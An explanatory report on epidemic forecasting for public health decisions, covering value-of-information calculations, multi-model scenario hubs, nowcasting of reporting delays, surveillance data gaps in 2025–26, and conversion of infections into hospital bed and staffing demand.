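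The direction of these results follows from the assumption that people are more careful when the forecast is worse. Their size depends on the chosen values, which describe a disease so contagious that each early case infects ten people. Record and Pershing also ask whether an exaggerated forecast might save lives. It might once, but people who see several exaggerated forecasts fail may ignore the next one.

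A more honest solution is to state the condition: 140 patients are likely if people keep mixing as they do now. The decision specification shows when this is necessary. Booking nurses doesn't change how many people catch flu, so the county can still compare the forecast with what happened. But if the county warns the public and fewer people catch flu as a result, a simple comparison would count the forecast as wrong because the warning worked.

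A forecast can also make itself true. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patient then does badly, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen even in a simple setting. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it is not useful for those choices. If it had improved treatment decisions, outcomes would have changed, and its old probabilities would no longer fit. Something similar could happen in an epidemic if officials sent few tests to a district where few cases were forecast, and then found few cases there.

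### When a better estimate is worth nothing

Before paying for a better forecast, the county health director can work out whether it could change the test order. Suppose that clinics will need either 16,000 or 26,000 tests, and that both are equally likely. The order costs $40,000, unused tests expire, and the director values the harm of turning one person away at $20. This example ignores the chance that tests run out before the delivery arrives.

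| Tests in stock and choice | Cost if clinics need 16,000 | Cost if clinics need 26,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, order none | $0 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 20,000, order 10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 12,000, order none | $80,000 | $280,000 | $180,000 |
| 12,000, order 10,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

With 20,000 tests in stock and no further information, the director should order, at a cost of $40,000. If she knew the demand in advance, she would order only when it was high, and the average cost would fall to $20,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $20,000 to her, provided that it arrives by 14 December. A real study would leave some doubt and be worth less. (The one-in-three threshold in the specification is the $40,000 order divided by the $120,000 loss it would prevent, which is the cost-loss rule.)

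With 12,000 tests in stock, demand is just as uncertain, but ordering is better in both cases. A perfect forecast would be worth nothing, because she would place the same order without it.

The general formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is:

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \sum_s p_s V(a,s) - \sum_s p_s \min_a V(a,s)$$

Here V is the cost of taking action a in situation s, and p is the probability of that situation. The first term is the lowest average cost when the decision maker chooses without knowing the situation, and the second is the average cost when they choose after learning it.

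*Value of information analysis for pandemic response* (Eze, Geard and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to intensive care beds. Its example is a hypothetical Asia-Pacific island settlement of 450,000 people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with nine beds for COVID-19 patients and the option to add up to 200. Nobody yet knew how contagious or severe the virus was, or how infectious children were. Learning the severity was worth the most. Learning how infectious children were could change the projected shortage by hundreds of beds, but it was worth nothing because the average shortage was above 200 whatever the answer, so the settlement would buy all 200 beds anyway.

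That value is zero partly because the team averaged the shortages before choosing how many beds to buy. Choosing first and then averaging the penalties gives a value of about two beds for learning about children and 37 for learning the severity, assuming the published shortages, equal probabilities and the same penalty for a surplus bed as for a missing one. Learning the severity is still worth more, but learning about children is worth very little rather than nothing.

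Information is also less useful to decision makers who can't afford to act on it. An Ebola study, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, compared 37 models and estimated that resolving every uncertainty would reduce cases by 57.3% with a high budget but only 18.7% with a low one. With the low budget, learning what the response would cost was at least as useful as learning which epidemic model was right.

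Waiting for more information before acting can do serious harm. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination*, a 2024 review by Shankar, Hartner and colleagues, describes a model of the 2015–16 yellow fever outbreak in Angola, which estimated that vaccinating 60 days later would have more than doubled the deaths. A study that slightly improved the vaccination plan but delayed it by two months would have done much more harm than good. *Control fast or control smart* (2018) discusses ways to weigh the benefits of waiting against those of acting early.

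### What happened when modellers tried it

Decision analysts recommended most of this before COVID-19. Manheim and colleagues advised policymakers and modellers to form partnerships before an emergency and agree on the priority questions. In *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*, published on 9 January 2020, Shearer, Moss and colleagues observed that national pandemic plans called for early estimates of a disease's spread and severity but didn't explain how officials would use them to choose a response.

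They proposed a decision model that would combine those estimates with simulations of each option and update its advice as data arrived. Officials would still weigh the social and political considerations. To demonstrate the model, they compared ways of distributing antiviral drugs in Australia during a flu pandemic. The outbreak evidence was hypothetical, so the example shows the calculation is possible but not that officials would find it useful.

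A few months later, Shea, Borchering and colleagues tried a similar approach with 16 modelling groups and 17 models (*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). The decision was when to reopen non-essential workplaces in a typical US county of 100,000 people. They compared four options, from reopening on 15 May 2020 to staying closed for six months, on five outcomes, including deaths, peak hospitalisations and days of closure.

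The first round exposed problems in how the options were defined, which better epidemiology would not have solved. Every group should have reported the same number of closed days for the option of staying closed, but their answers varied widely because some counted from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order. Another option, reopening when cases fell to 1% of their peak, was useless because in several models cases never fell that far. After a discussion, the organisers defined the terms and changed the trigger to 5%, and the groups ran their models again.

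In the second round, the models' estimates of infections differed greatly, but their rankings of the options were mostly the same. Staying closed was best for every health outcome and worst for days of closure. In the combined results, a county with 200 hospital beds had an 11% chance of running out of them if workplaces stayed closed and a 34% chance if they reopened two weeks after the peak. The median peaks for those two options were similar, so a summary with only medians would have hidden the difference in risk.

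Shea and colleagues later compared the projections with outcomes in 84 similar counties that had stayed closed. The median number of reported deaths was 48, against a projected 73, and the projected range was much wider than the observed one. This is reassuring about the projections for one option, but it can't confirm the ranking, because the comparison doesn't cover the other three. The exercise shows that many modelling groups can work from one specification, and that they need to discuss it. Since no actual county official had to choose, there is no evidence that it led to a better decision.

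It was also too slow. The first results were due on 15 June, a month after the earliest reopening date, and the final ones on 12 July.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which built partly on this exercise, began producing projections for public health agencies in December 2020. Runge and colleagues, some of whom worked on the hub, reviewed its first 17 rounds. Three rounds compared possible decisions, and six combined a decision with an uncertainty, which shows whether the best choice depends on something unknown. The other eight covered only uncertainties, such as the properties of a new variant. Consultation with a specific public health partner strongly influenced the design of six of the 17 rounds.

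The process worked well in one pair of rounds. Round 14 compared booster vaccination for older people with a broader campaign, to inform CDC's vaccine advisers. When the hub presented the results, policymakers wanted to know whether releasing boosters earlier would help, so the next round examined that.

### Is there time for this in an emergency?

The hub took between 3 and 86 days to design a round, with a median of 32.5. An official facing an outbreak that doubles every week can reasonably object that this takes too long. Manheim and colleagues partly agree. They think modelling is best done beforehand, and that expert judgement, exercises and other methods without models are typically more valuable for decisions in real time.

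Leaving the question vague saves little time if the modellers then answer the wrong one. Shea and colleagues point out that teams end up clarifying terms anyway, in unplanned revisions, and that an official in a hurry can act on the first round's results while the second round is under way. When time is very short, Runge and colleagues would accept a few simple scenarios from simplified models. Practice also saves time. During the Omicron wave, the hub produced repeat results just over two weeks apart.

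Much of the specification can also be written before an outbreak starts. Shankar and colleagues note that many epidemics raise the same needs, particularly forecasts of healthcare demand and comparisons of when to intervene. A county could keep a question template for ordering tests that already lists the person who signs the order, the supplier's dates and the usual lead time. When an outbreak begins, the director would only need to add the current stock, check the options and confirm the threshold. The hub already uses a standard template for its scenarios. Shearer and colleagues recommend including models in the emergency exercises that many governments already hold. Pepin, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 41 researchers, advisers and decision makers for *Practitioner perspectives on informing decisions in One Health sectors with predictive models*. They suggest separate standards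 for models built during an emergency and those built to prepare for one.

The evidence that templates save time is indirect, because the hub's teams also had existing models and months of practice when they sped up. A template can also preserve the assumptions of the last emergency. Many countries entered the 2009 flu pandemic with plans based on the much more lethal H5N1 bird flu, and had to adjust them quickly when the new virus proved milder. A template for closing schools should therefore leave disease severity blank and include room for options nobody has considered yet.

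## Correcting for unreliable surveillance data

A health director and her modellers can agree on the right question and still get a wrong answer if the counts that go into the model are late, incomplete or measured differently from last month's. On 1 December 2026, the newest national figures for coronavirus in US wastewater covered samples taken up to 21 November, and Thanksgiving had delayed some reports. Ladyzhets (2026), in *National COVID-19 trends, December 1*, warned that levels in many places were probably higher than the data showed.

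People often call all such problems "bad data", but they distort a chart in different ways and need different corrections.

| Fault | How it shows in a chart | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting delay | The last few days slope down, then rise as reports arrive | A nowcast |
| Later revision | Figures that looked final move up or down | Saved copies of earlier versions |
| Changing test rates | Cases rise and fall with the number of tests | Test counts, hospital admissions |
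| Under-detection | Nothing visible, because the whole series is too low | An independent estimate of infections |
| Missing places or groups | A jump when a site joins or leaves, or nothing at all | Comparing only sites that report throughout |
| Changed definition | A sudden step that related data don't share | Recalculating old figures under the new rule |

Reporting delays hide cases only temporarily. *Nowcast-It*, a paper about software that corrects for these delays, gives typical delays of several days for influenza and Ebola and months for tuberculosis. Revisions can also remove cases, for example when a laboratory finds that it counted a patient twice. Someone has to keep every version of a figure to learn how much it usually changes. In a training exercise from ACCIDDA, a US modelling centre, students retrieve Maryland's flu admissions as they stood on 10 February 2025, estimate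 the final numbers, and then compare their estimates with the 21 March version.

When testing changes, reported cases can fall even as infections rise. If a county runs 1,000 tests one week and finds 100 cases, then runs 500 the next week and finds 60, reported cases fall by 40% while the share of positive tests rises from 10% to 12%. That share is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when clinics save their tests for the sickest patients. Ladyzhets notes that US healthcare facilities now test for COVID-19 much less rigorously than they did earlier in the pandemic. CDC reports several times more emergency visits for flu than for COVID-19, and some of that gap may come from the less rigorous testing.

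Places missing from the data are harder to notice. According to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), CDC's national wastewater system had about 1,300 testing sites in June 2026, clustered in cities and in states with strong programmes such as New York and California. Suppose a state has ten city sites with a reading of 8 and ten rural sites with a reading of 4, for an average of 6. If five rural sites close, the average rises 11% to 6.7, even though the amount of virus has not increased anywhere.

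### When the definition changes

CDC sorts wastewater readings into categories from "very low" to "very high". It has raised the thresholds twice in about a year, so the same reading can now get a milder label. CDC's new map showed Washington state's late August 2026 reading of 4.84 as "low". The reading would have been "moderate" under the thresholds in CDC's *State/Territory Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses*, which applied until mid-August 2026. Lohr (2026) calculated in *CDC Wastewater Viral Activity Level Maps* that it would have been "high" under the December 2024 categories, and that 25 states would move to a higher category if CDC went back to those rules.

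An agency may have good reasons to recalibrate a scale, but a health department that had agreed to act at "high" would now act later without having decided to. The scale can also shift without being recalibrated. CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* explains that the reading compares current virus levels with low levels at the same site over the past 24 months. If levels never fall very far in that time, the baseline rises and the same amount of virus gets a lower reading. A threshold for action should therefore refer to the underlying number and the version of the method, not to the colour on a map.

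Death counts can change in the same way. In September 2026, CIDRAP's *CDC’s new tracking method for measles deaths puzzles experts* reported that CDC had stopped using state reports to count measles deaths and now relied on death certificates that give measles as the underlying cause. Pennsylvania had reported four measles-associated deaths that year, but CDC stated on its website that no 2026 death record met the new test. One of the four was a woman with an active measles infection who also had severe asthma and lung disease, so reasonable people could classify her death either way. If someone joins the two series, the change in method will make measles deaths appear to stop.

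### Nowcasting, step by step

Suppose it is Friday night, and hospitals in the invented county report each flu admission the same day, the next day or two days later. Statisticians call a table of these admissions by date and reporting delay a reporting triangle.

| Day of admission | Reported same day | Reported next day | Reported two days later | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
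| Monday | 46 | 26 | 18 | 90 | 90 |
| Tuesday | 49 | 31 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Wednesday | 55 | 33 | 22 | 110 | 110 |
| Thursday | 59 | 37 | not yet known | 96 | 120 |
| Friday | 65 | not yet known | not yet known | 65 | 130 |

Admissions are growing by about ten a day, although the totals so far seem to show them peaking on Wednesday and then falling by 41% in two days. The nowcast is calculated as follows.

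1. Estimate the share reported after each delay. Monday to Wednesday are complete, with 300 admissions. Hospitals reported 150 of them on the same day and 240 by the end of the next day, which gives shares of 50% and 80%.
2. Divide the recent counts by those shares. Thursday's estimate is 96 ÷ 0.8 = 120, and Friday's is 65 ÷ 0.5 = 130.
3. Measure how wrong this method usually is. The modellers go back to earlier dates, hide the reports that arrived later, and repeat the first two steps. Suppose that in 18 of 20 such rehearsals the number of late reports was between 70% and 140% of the estimate. The method expects 65 late reports for Friday, so the plausible range is 46 to 91.
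4. Add the reports already received. Friday's final count will probably be between 111 and 156.
5. Carry the whole range into the forecast. A forecasting model should start many times from different values in the range. If it starts only from 130, its prediction intervals will be too narrow.

In symbols, with C for the count so far on day t and F for the share that hospitals normally report within d days:

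$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{C_t}{F_d}$$

Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a method close to this one into a free software package, described in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. (This is a different Johnson from the one who led the North Carolina interviews.) Their version also uses the incomplete days to estimate the shares, which keeps the shares up to date. It adjusts for days with no reports yet, since zero divided by any share is still zero.

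They tested it on German COVID-19 hospital admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. The nowcasts were consistently less biased than the raw data. The 50% intervals contained the eventual figure 55% of the time and the 95% intervals 96% of the time, so the intervals were close to accurate but slightly wider than necessary. They also found a software bug in the earlier German method they had built on. Without the bug, the national error was 12% lower.

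Many agencies deal with reporting delays by leaving out the latest data. England's official norovirus reports omit the most recent week because about 20% of each week's cases are reported after the week has ended. In *An application of nowcasting methods*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that week's cases for the winter of 2023–24. They compared methods using the weighted interval score, a measure of error that penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome. A simple method, which assumed that each day would match the same day a week earlier, scored 7.73. The best nowcast scored 2.29 and took ten seconds to run. The comparison somewhat favours the nowcast, because the score penalises the simple method for giving no range.

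### Holidays and other changes in reporting

The nowcast works only if hospitals report about as quickly as they did before. Suppose the Friday in the table is the day after Thanksgiving. Half the clerks are at home, so hospitals report only 30% of admissions on the same day. With 130 admissions, the county receives 39 reports. The nowcast still divides by 50% and gives 78, so it shows a steep fall in admissions that never happened.

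After the holiday, the nowcast can be too high instead. The slow holiday reports might lower the estimated same-day share to 40%. When the clerks return and report 65 of 130 admissions on the same day, the model will divide 65 by 0.4 and estimate 163 admissions. Schienle and colleagues (2026) found that the Christmas break caused some nowcasting models in Germany to estimate too high in early January 2025.

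Some of these changes are regular enough to correct for. Most places report little at weekends, and when Johnson, Tang and colleagues made a separate nowcast for each day of the week, the error in the German data fell by 7%. Using twice as much history reduced it by 6%. A longer history makes the estimated shares steadier, but slower to reflect changes in how hospitals report.

Borrowing shares from elsewhere is riskier. A small county with few cases might use the national shares because its own are erratic. In Germany, reports on children under five took 3.7 days on average to arrive, compared with 5.9 for people aged 35 to 59. When the team applied the national shares to the young children, the error more than doubled, because those shares implied that many reports were still to come when most had already arrived.

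Over Christmas, when reporting can slow suddenly, a cautious agency could switch to a model that ignores the incomplete days and projects forward from the last complete week. Mellor and colleagues tested one. Its error was 4.57, twice that of the best nowcast, but a sudden slowdown in reporting can't distort its forecasts in the same way. Adding another source of data doesn't always help. When they gave the model the symptoms people had entered into the health service's online advice tool, its error rose to 10.28, which was worse than repeating last week's figures.

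### How many infections surveillance misses

Nowcasting can't account for infections in people who never took a test. To estimate the ascertainment rate, modellers need information from outside the case reports. They commonly use four approaches, shown here with invented numbers.

Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections. If a disease kills one in 200 infected people and a city records 20 deaths, about 4,000 people caught it a few weeks earlier. If the city reported 800 of those infections, it detected 20% of them. This estimate is out of date by the time the deaths occur, and its accuracy depends on the assumed death rate. If the disease kills one in 100 instead, there were about 2,000 infections and the city detected 40% of them.

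Testing travellers can help estimate infections early in an outbreak, when the source country tests few people. Suppose another country tests all 1,500 passengers arriving from a city of one million and finds three infected. That suggests about 2,000 current infections in the city. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 5,800 because of chance alone, and people who can afford to fly may be infected at a different rate from other residents.

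Serological surveys test blood for antibodies, which show past infection. If 6% of a random sample of a county's residents test positive and the county has reported cases in 1% of its population, it seems to have detected one infection in six. But if the test is positive for 2% of people who were never infected, only about 4% of the sample had been infected, and the county detected one in four. Antibodies also take weeks to develop and can fade.

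Wastewater surveillance covers people who never see a doctor. It is good for tracking trends, but estimating the number of infections from it requires knowing how much virus each person sheds. It can also miss cases. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) reports that wastewater surveillance identified one of two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Two cases are too few to calculate a detection rate, but they show that a negative sample does not prove measles is absent.

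Because these methods fail for different reasons, agreement between two of them is worth more than a precise answer from one.

A constant ascertainment rate cancels out of growth estimates, as it does for Rt, but a changing rate biases them. In this example, infections grow by 20% a week.

| Week | True infections | Cases if surveillance always detects 20% | Cases if detection falls from 20% to 15% to 10% |
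|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 240 | 180 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 288 | 144 |

With a falling rate, cases shrink by 10% and then by 20% while the epidemic keeps growing. The growth in cases C is the growth in infections I multiplied by the change in the ascertainment rate a:

$$\frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}} = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}} \times \frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}$$

From the first week to the second, the change is a factor of 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. Detection is most likely to change rapidly at the worst time, when cases surge and laboratories run out of tests.

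Under-detection can distort a model's predictions even when the detection rate is constant. If a town of 100,000 has reported 10,000 cases and detects one infection in five, about half the town has already had the disease. A transmission model that treats those 10,000 cases as the total number of infections will count far too many people as still susceptible and predict a later and larger peak than the town is likely to see.

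### Data supply in 2025 and 2026

Even a well-designed correction fails when the data stops arriving. Milton's *Under the Trump Administration, US health data collection is faltering* describes an October 2025 audit of CDC's public data catalogue, which found that updates had paused for 46% of the 82 databases CDC had been updating at least monthly. Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* reports that only one of the 38 paused databases had new data by 2 December, though some have resumed since.

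The audit's findings are less alarming for short-term forecasts than the total number of paused databases suggests, because 87% were vaccination databases and only a handful covered emergency visits for respiratory disease and overdoses. The losses matter more for scenario projections, which need data on how many people have been vaccinated. The audit couldn't establish why the updates had stopped. A health department spokesperson told Scientific American that such changes were routine data management, and denied that the CDC had stopped reporting flu, COVID-19 or RSV, a common winter respiratory virus.

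Other changes may affect what CDC can do in future. In September 2025, HHS indefinitely paused a project to publish real-time data on 127 notifiable diseases, according to Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that CDC had cut about 30% of its workforce and was still behind other health agencies in rehiring in October 2026. Global Biodefense's *Federal Health Data Takes Biggest Hit* (2026) describes a tracker listing nearly 400 federal datasets the government has deleted or altered, 40% of them relevant to public health surveillance.

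Wastewater surveillance has had the least certain funding. It expanded with more than $500 million of temporary COVID-19 money. In February 2026, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that a new spending law seemed to have averted a crisis. Two months later, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that CDC had exhausted its supplemental funds and would have no money to run the national programme after 30 September. A senior CDC official then said, however, in Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) that the department was keeping the system going with unspent money from earlier years.

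The system was still publishing in late November, but its future depends on Congress. The administration proposed cutting the system's budget from $125 million to $25 million a year, according to Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026). A bipartisan group is instead backing a bill to strengthen the system. The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026) reported on 1 December that the bipartisan proposal came days after the United States lost its measles elimination status.

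Poorer countries also lost data when the United States cut its foreign aid in early 2025. The US government ended its contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had given many countries their best figures on births, child deaths and vaccination. In March 2025, WHO warned that its measles and rubella network of more than 700 laboratories, which the United States had funded alone, could soon shut down. When a laboratory closes, fewer cases are confirmed, even if just as many people are infected.

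State governments collect much of the US data before CDC does, so when a federal feed is missing, a translation layer can sometimes get the data from the states instead. For instance, Ladyzhets noticed that New York's latest wastewater results were on the state's own dashboard but apparently not yet on CDC's. Using state sources takes staff time, and it works best in states that already have good surveillance.

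### What to record with each number

Someone who receives a risk estimate can't tell which of these problems affect it unless the translation layer reports them. The layer should report five things about each input, shown here for the invented county's flu admissions.

| Item | Entry on Friday 4 December |
|---|---|
| Age | The newest admissions are from 28 November, six days ago |
| Completeness | 85% of the expected reports for that week have arrived |
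| Coverage | Five of the county's six hospitals take part; none in the north does |
| Revision history | First figures have usually risen by 4% to 12%; no change of definition since October |
| Withholding rule | Give no estimate if under 70% of reports have arrived or the data is over 14 days old |

Completeness and coverage are easy to confuse. If all five participating hospitals report on time, completeness is 100%, but the county still has no data from the north.

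The age of the data matters because a forecast starts from the last available data, not from the day someone reads it. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a report for the country's health ministry dated 1 August 2025. The report used COVID-19 data up to 27 July, but its flu data ended on 19 July because of reporting delays. Both forecasts ran for 28 days from those dates, so on the day of the report the COVID-19 forecast extended 23 days ahead and the flu forecast only 15.

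The agency should write the rule for withholding estimates before the season begins, when nobody yet has a reason to want a particular answer. CDC already does something similar by marking states without enough wastewater data as "Limited/No data". A busy reader may take a blank space to mean that nothing is wrong, and the places with the weakest surveillance will be blank most often. The tool should therefore show the last reliable estimate with its date, and name someone to call. For databases that stop updating altogether, the auditors recommend displaying the reason, the next expected update and the conditions for resuming, according to the American College of Physicians' *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates*.

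### Data confidence beside the risk level

A tool that combines risk and data quality into one score, by lowering the risk when the data is poor, can hide differences that matter to decision makers. Suppose one county has complete data and a 30% chance of running out of beds. In the next county, half the hospitals haven't reported, and the tool halves the model's estimate from 60% to 30% to allow for the missing reports. Both managers see the same score, but the first can decide about extra nurses, while the second should be phoning the hospitals that haven't reported. Those hospitals may be too overwhelmed to report, in which case the missing reports should have raised the score.

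A tool should show the risk and the confidence in the data together. CDC's wastewater map does this with a colour for the virus level and dashed lines over states where few sites report.

The confidence label beside a probability should cover only data faults that the model can't measure, such as a hospital that stopped reporting yesterday or a definition that changed last week. There is no record of past errors for these faults. For ordinary reporting delay, past errors show how wide the range should be, so that uncertainty belongs inside the probability. Forecasters rightly object that if the label covers it too, a manager may count the same doubt twice, for example by mentally reducing a 30% probability marked "low confidence" to 15%.

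A second label also gives people more to interpret, and many health departments already lack staff who can interpret a forecast. Managers can use it as an excuse to wait. If they have to choose today and can't get better data, the label may not change the decision.

Labels also get lost when people repeat the result. In August 2026, the *COVID-19 Weather Report* (2026) from People's CDC, an advocacy group unconnected with the CDC, put Mississippi's "high" level in its map heading. Only the accompanying text explained that Mississippi was one of seven states with limited coverage, meaning the data came from less than 5% of the population. A tool can make such omissions less likely by putting both the level and the coverage in the phrase that people will copy, such as "High, based on under 5% of the state's population."

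## Adding treatment capacity to the forecast

A forecast based on good data may still not show whether hospitals will cope. *SEIR+D epidemic modeling of infectious disease dynamics in Ebolowa* (2026) estimates that about 711 people would need hospital care at the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic in Ebolowa, a town in Cameroon whose referral hospital has about 200 beds. In April 2020, Northwell Health, a chain of 17 hospitals in New York, had 3,425 COVID-19 patients on its busiest day, according to ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*. The 711 patients would have been about a fifth of Northwell's peak, but they would need about three and a half times as many beds as Ebolowa's referral hospital has, even if every bed were empty.

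Modellers often leave capacity out because they don't have the figures. Case reports go to health departments, while hospitals, ministries and suppliers hold the data on beds, rosters and oxygen. In the first months of COVID-19, so few US hospitals reported their bed use that the federal data was unreliable, and *Modeling the disruptive impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on nurses’ supply* (2026) used other estimates instead. Data on staff and protective equipment is scarcer than data on beds. *A systematic literature review on public health and healthcare resources*, from the European preparedness project PANDEM-2, covers 147 articles on pandemic resources, of which 57 gave values for intensive care beds, 12 for health workers and eight for protective equipment.

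Existing capacity figures may count different things. In early 2020, British ministers spoke of about 8,000 ventilators in the UK. Mateen, Wilde and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*, found 4,123 working beds for ventilated patients in England on the first day of reporting. England has 84% of the UK's population, so the rest of the UK is too small to account for the gap. The lower figure included a bed only if it had the staff and resources to take a patient. A month later the reporting form changed, and its new columns showed that hospitals' earlier critical care figures hadn't followed the usual definition.

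Capacity also changes faster than most data are updated. If ten nurses call in sick on Monday morning, a hospital may have to close beds that Sunday's report listed as open.

Even a measure called "hospital demand" may leave out capacity. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares that winter's peak in combined COVID-19, flu and RSV hospitalisations, 19.3 per 100,000 people, with 21 the winter before. A hospital that had lost a tenth of its nurses between the two winters could have had a harder time in the second, despite the lower peak.

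### From infections to occupied beds

Here is the conversion for an invented region where infections double every seven days.

1. Count infections by age. A week ago, 2,000 people caught the disease in one day, 1,600 of them under 65 and 400 older.
2. Apply the severity. If 1% of the younger group and 8.5% of the older group need hospital care, that makes 16 and 34 patients.
3. Allow for the delay. If people reach hospital seven days after infection, those 50 patients arrive today.
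4. Add the patients who are already there. If everyone stays nine days, the hospitals still hold today's admissions and those of the previous eight days: 50 + 45 + 41 + 37 + 34 + 30 + 28 + 25 + 23 = 313.
5. Project forward. If growth continues, 626 patients will need beds in a week.

In symbols:

$$A_t = \sum_g h_g\, I_{g,\,t-d} \qquad\qquad B_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} A_{t-k}\, S_k$$

Here I is the number of new infections in age group g, h is the share of that group who need hospital care, and d is the delay. A is the number of admissions, S is the share of patients still in hospital k days after admission, and B is the number of occupied beds.

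A common shortcut is to multiply today's admissions by the length of stay, which gives 450. That is too many for today and too few for next week. The shortcut works only when admissions are steady, because it assumes that each of the last nine days had as many admissions as today.

Because of the seven-day delay, everyone counted in the figure of 626 has already caught the disease. Closing schools today would be too late to change that figure, so the region can only prepare for those patients.

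Small mistakes in the assumed severity can matter more than the shortcut. In spring 2020, US states reported that from 6% to more than 20% of people with confirmed COVID-19 went to hospital. Nathaniel Hupert, a disease modeller at Weill Cornell Medicine, told ProPublica that antibody surveys put the share in New York City closer to 2% of everyone infected. Both figures can be right, since most infected people were never tested. But a modeller who multiplies infections by a rate meant for confirmed cases will predict several times too many hospital patients.

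The average stay is not enough either. In the last column, half the patients stay three days and half stay 15, so the average is still nine days.

| Admissions, now 50 a day, have been | Beds if everyone stays 9 days | Beds if half stay 3 days and half stay 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every week | 313 | 273 |
| Steady | 450 | 450 |
| Halving every week | 691 | 904 |

Real stays look more like the last column. In *Data-driven modelling of IRCU patient flow during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Navas-Ortega, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) report a median stay of five days and a mean of about nine at a respiratory unit in Granada, with some patients staying more than 40 days. Long-stay patients build up and leave slowly, so wards can stay full for weeks after admissions start to fall. Austria's forecasters had this problem after their second COVID-19 peak, when their model tended to discharge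 patients from intensive care too quickly, according to *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*.

Stays also change with the virus and the patients' ages. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* used average stays of 11 days in a ward bed and 14 in intensive care when it forecast demand for the second half of April 2020. It assumed that the age mix of cases wouldn't change, which is reasonable for two weeks but would soon be wrong if the virus got into care homes.

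### How many patients can hospitals treat?

Supply needs a calculation of its own. A hospital can treat only as many patients as its scarcest resource allows, and other patients already take up some of that room:

$$\text{Room left} = \min(\text{beds},\ \text{nurses} \times \text{patients per nurse},\ \text{oxygen},\ \dots) - \text{other patients}$$

Each limit is a number of patients. Suppose the invented region has plenty of oxygen and drugs, and 300 patients with other conditions.

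| What the planner counts | Patients the region can treat | Room left for epidemic patients | Time until full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical beds | 900 | 600 | 6 to 7 days |
| 150 nurses on duty, five patients each | 750 | 450 | 3 to 4 days |
| The same, with 10% of nurses off sick | 675 | 375 | Under 2 days |

The region will run out of nurses the day after tomorrow, but a planner who counts only beds will think there is nearly a week to prepare. Postponing operations to free 100 staffed beds would gain between two and three days. Even doubling the region's capacity for epidemic patients from 375 to 750 would gain only a week, because demand doubles every week.

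A hospital's headline capacity can be far higher than its staffed capacity. London's Nightingale field hospital had space for 4,000 beds in theory, but it never had more than 112 in operation, and it had 66 patients at its peak. Nobody should have added 4,000 to a forecast of available beds. These figures don't prove that the Nightingale couldn't have found more staff, because ordinary hospitals mostly had room.

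The nurses model mentioned above assumes 0.23 occupied beds per employed nurse. That is more than four nurses per bed, because wards run day and night. At that ratio, staffing 100 extra beds would take more than 400 nurses. The true number for a ward is lower, because the ratio also counts nurses who work in clinics.

Those nurses can catch the disease too, so a wave that fills the beds also keeps staff at home. Planners therefore can't treat demand for care and the supply of staff as separate risks. One Australian interviewee told Christen and colleagues that attention there moved from intensive care occupancy towards admissions and staff absence, particularly during the Omicron wave.

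A fall in the number of other patients can free many hospital beds during an epidemic. At the lowest point during England's first wave, patients without COVID-19 occupied 53,136 fewer general beds than in the preceding months, a fall of nearly 59%. In the United States, visits to emergency departments fell by 42%. Hospitals planned some of this reduction, for example by cancelling operations. But doctors also believed that people with heart attacks and strokes were staying at home, so some beds were empty because people were going without care.

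Converting beds also leaves fewer for other patients. England added 2,711 beds for ventilated patients at the peak, largely by repurposing others, and at one point had 8,508 fewer general beds than before. A tool that includes the added ventilator beds should also subtract the general beds lost.

Across England, patients never filled more than 62% of ventilator beds. Yet 23 of the 125 hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, filled all of theirs on at least one day. On nearly all of those days, a neighbouring trust had room. Mateen and colleagues calculate that sharing patients evenly could have prevented about 95% of the days at full capacity. That is an upper limit, since moving someone on a ventilator takes a crew and carries risks. But the potential to prevent local shortages is a good reason to forecast at the level where transfers happen, rather than for a whole country.

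Adding capacity also takes time. Northwell took two weeks to expand from 4,000 beds to 6,000, and its vice president said the 500 agency nurses it brought in came a week later than they should have.

When Navas-Ortega and colleagues simulated a surge in a hospital unit with a limit of 75 patients, faster recovery lowered the peak number of patients only from 138 to 136. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the improvement in recovery applied only to patients on breathing support and halved every two weeks. The simulated unit was also much busier than the real one, whose 249 patients over five months would have filled about 15 beds on an average day.

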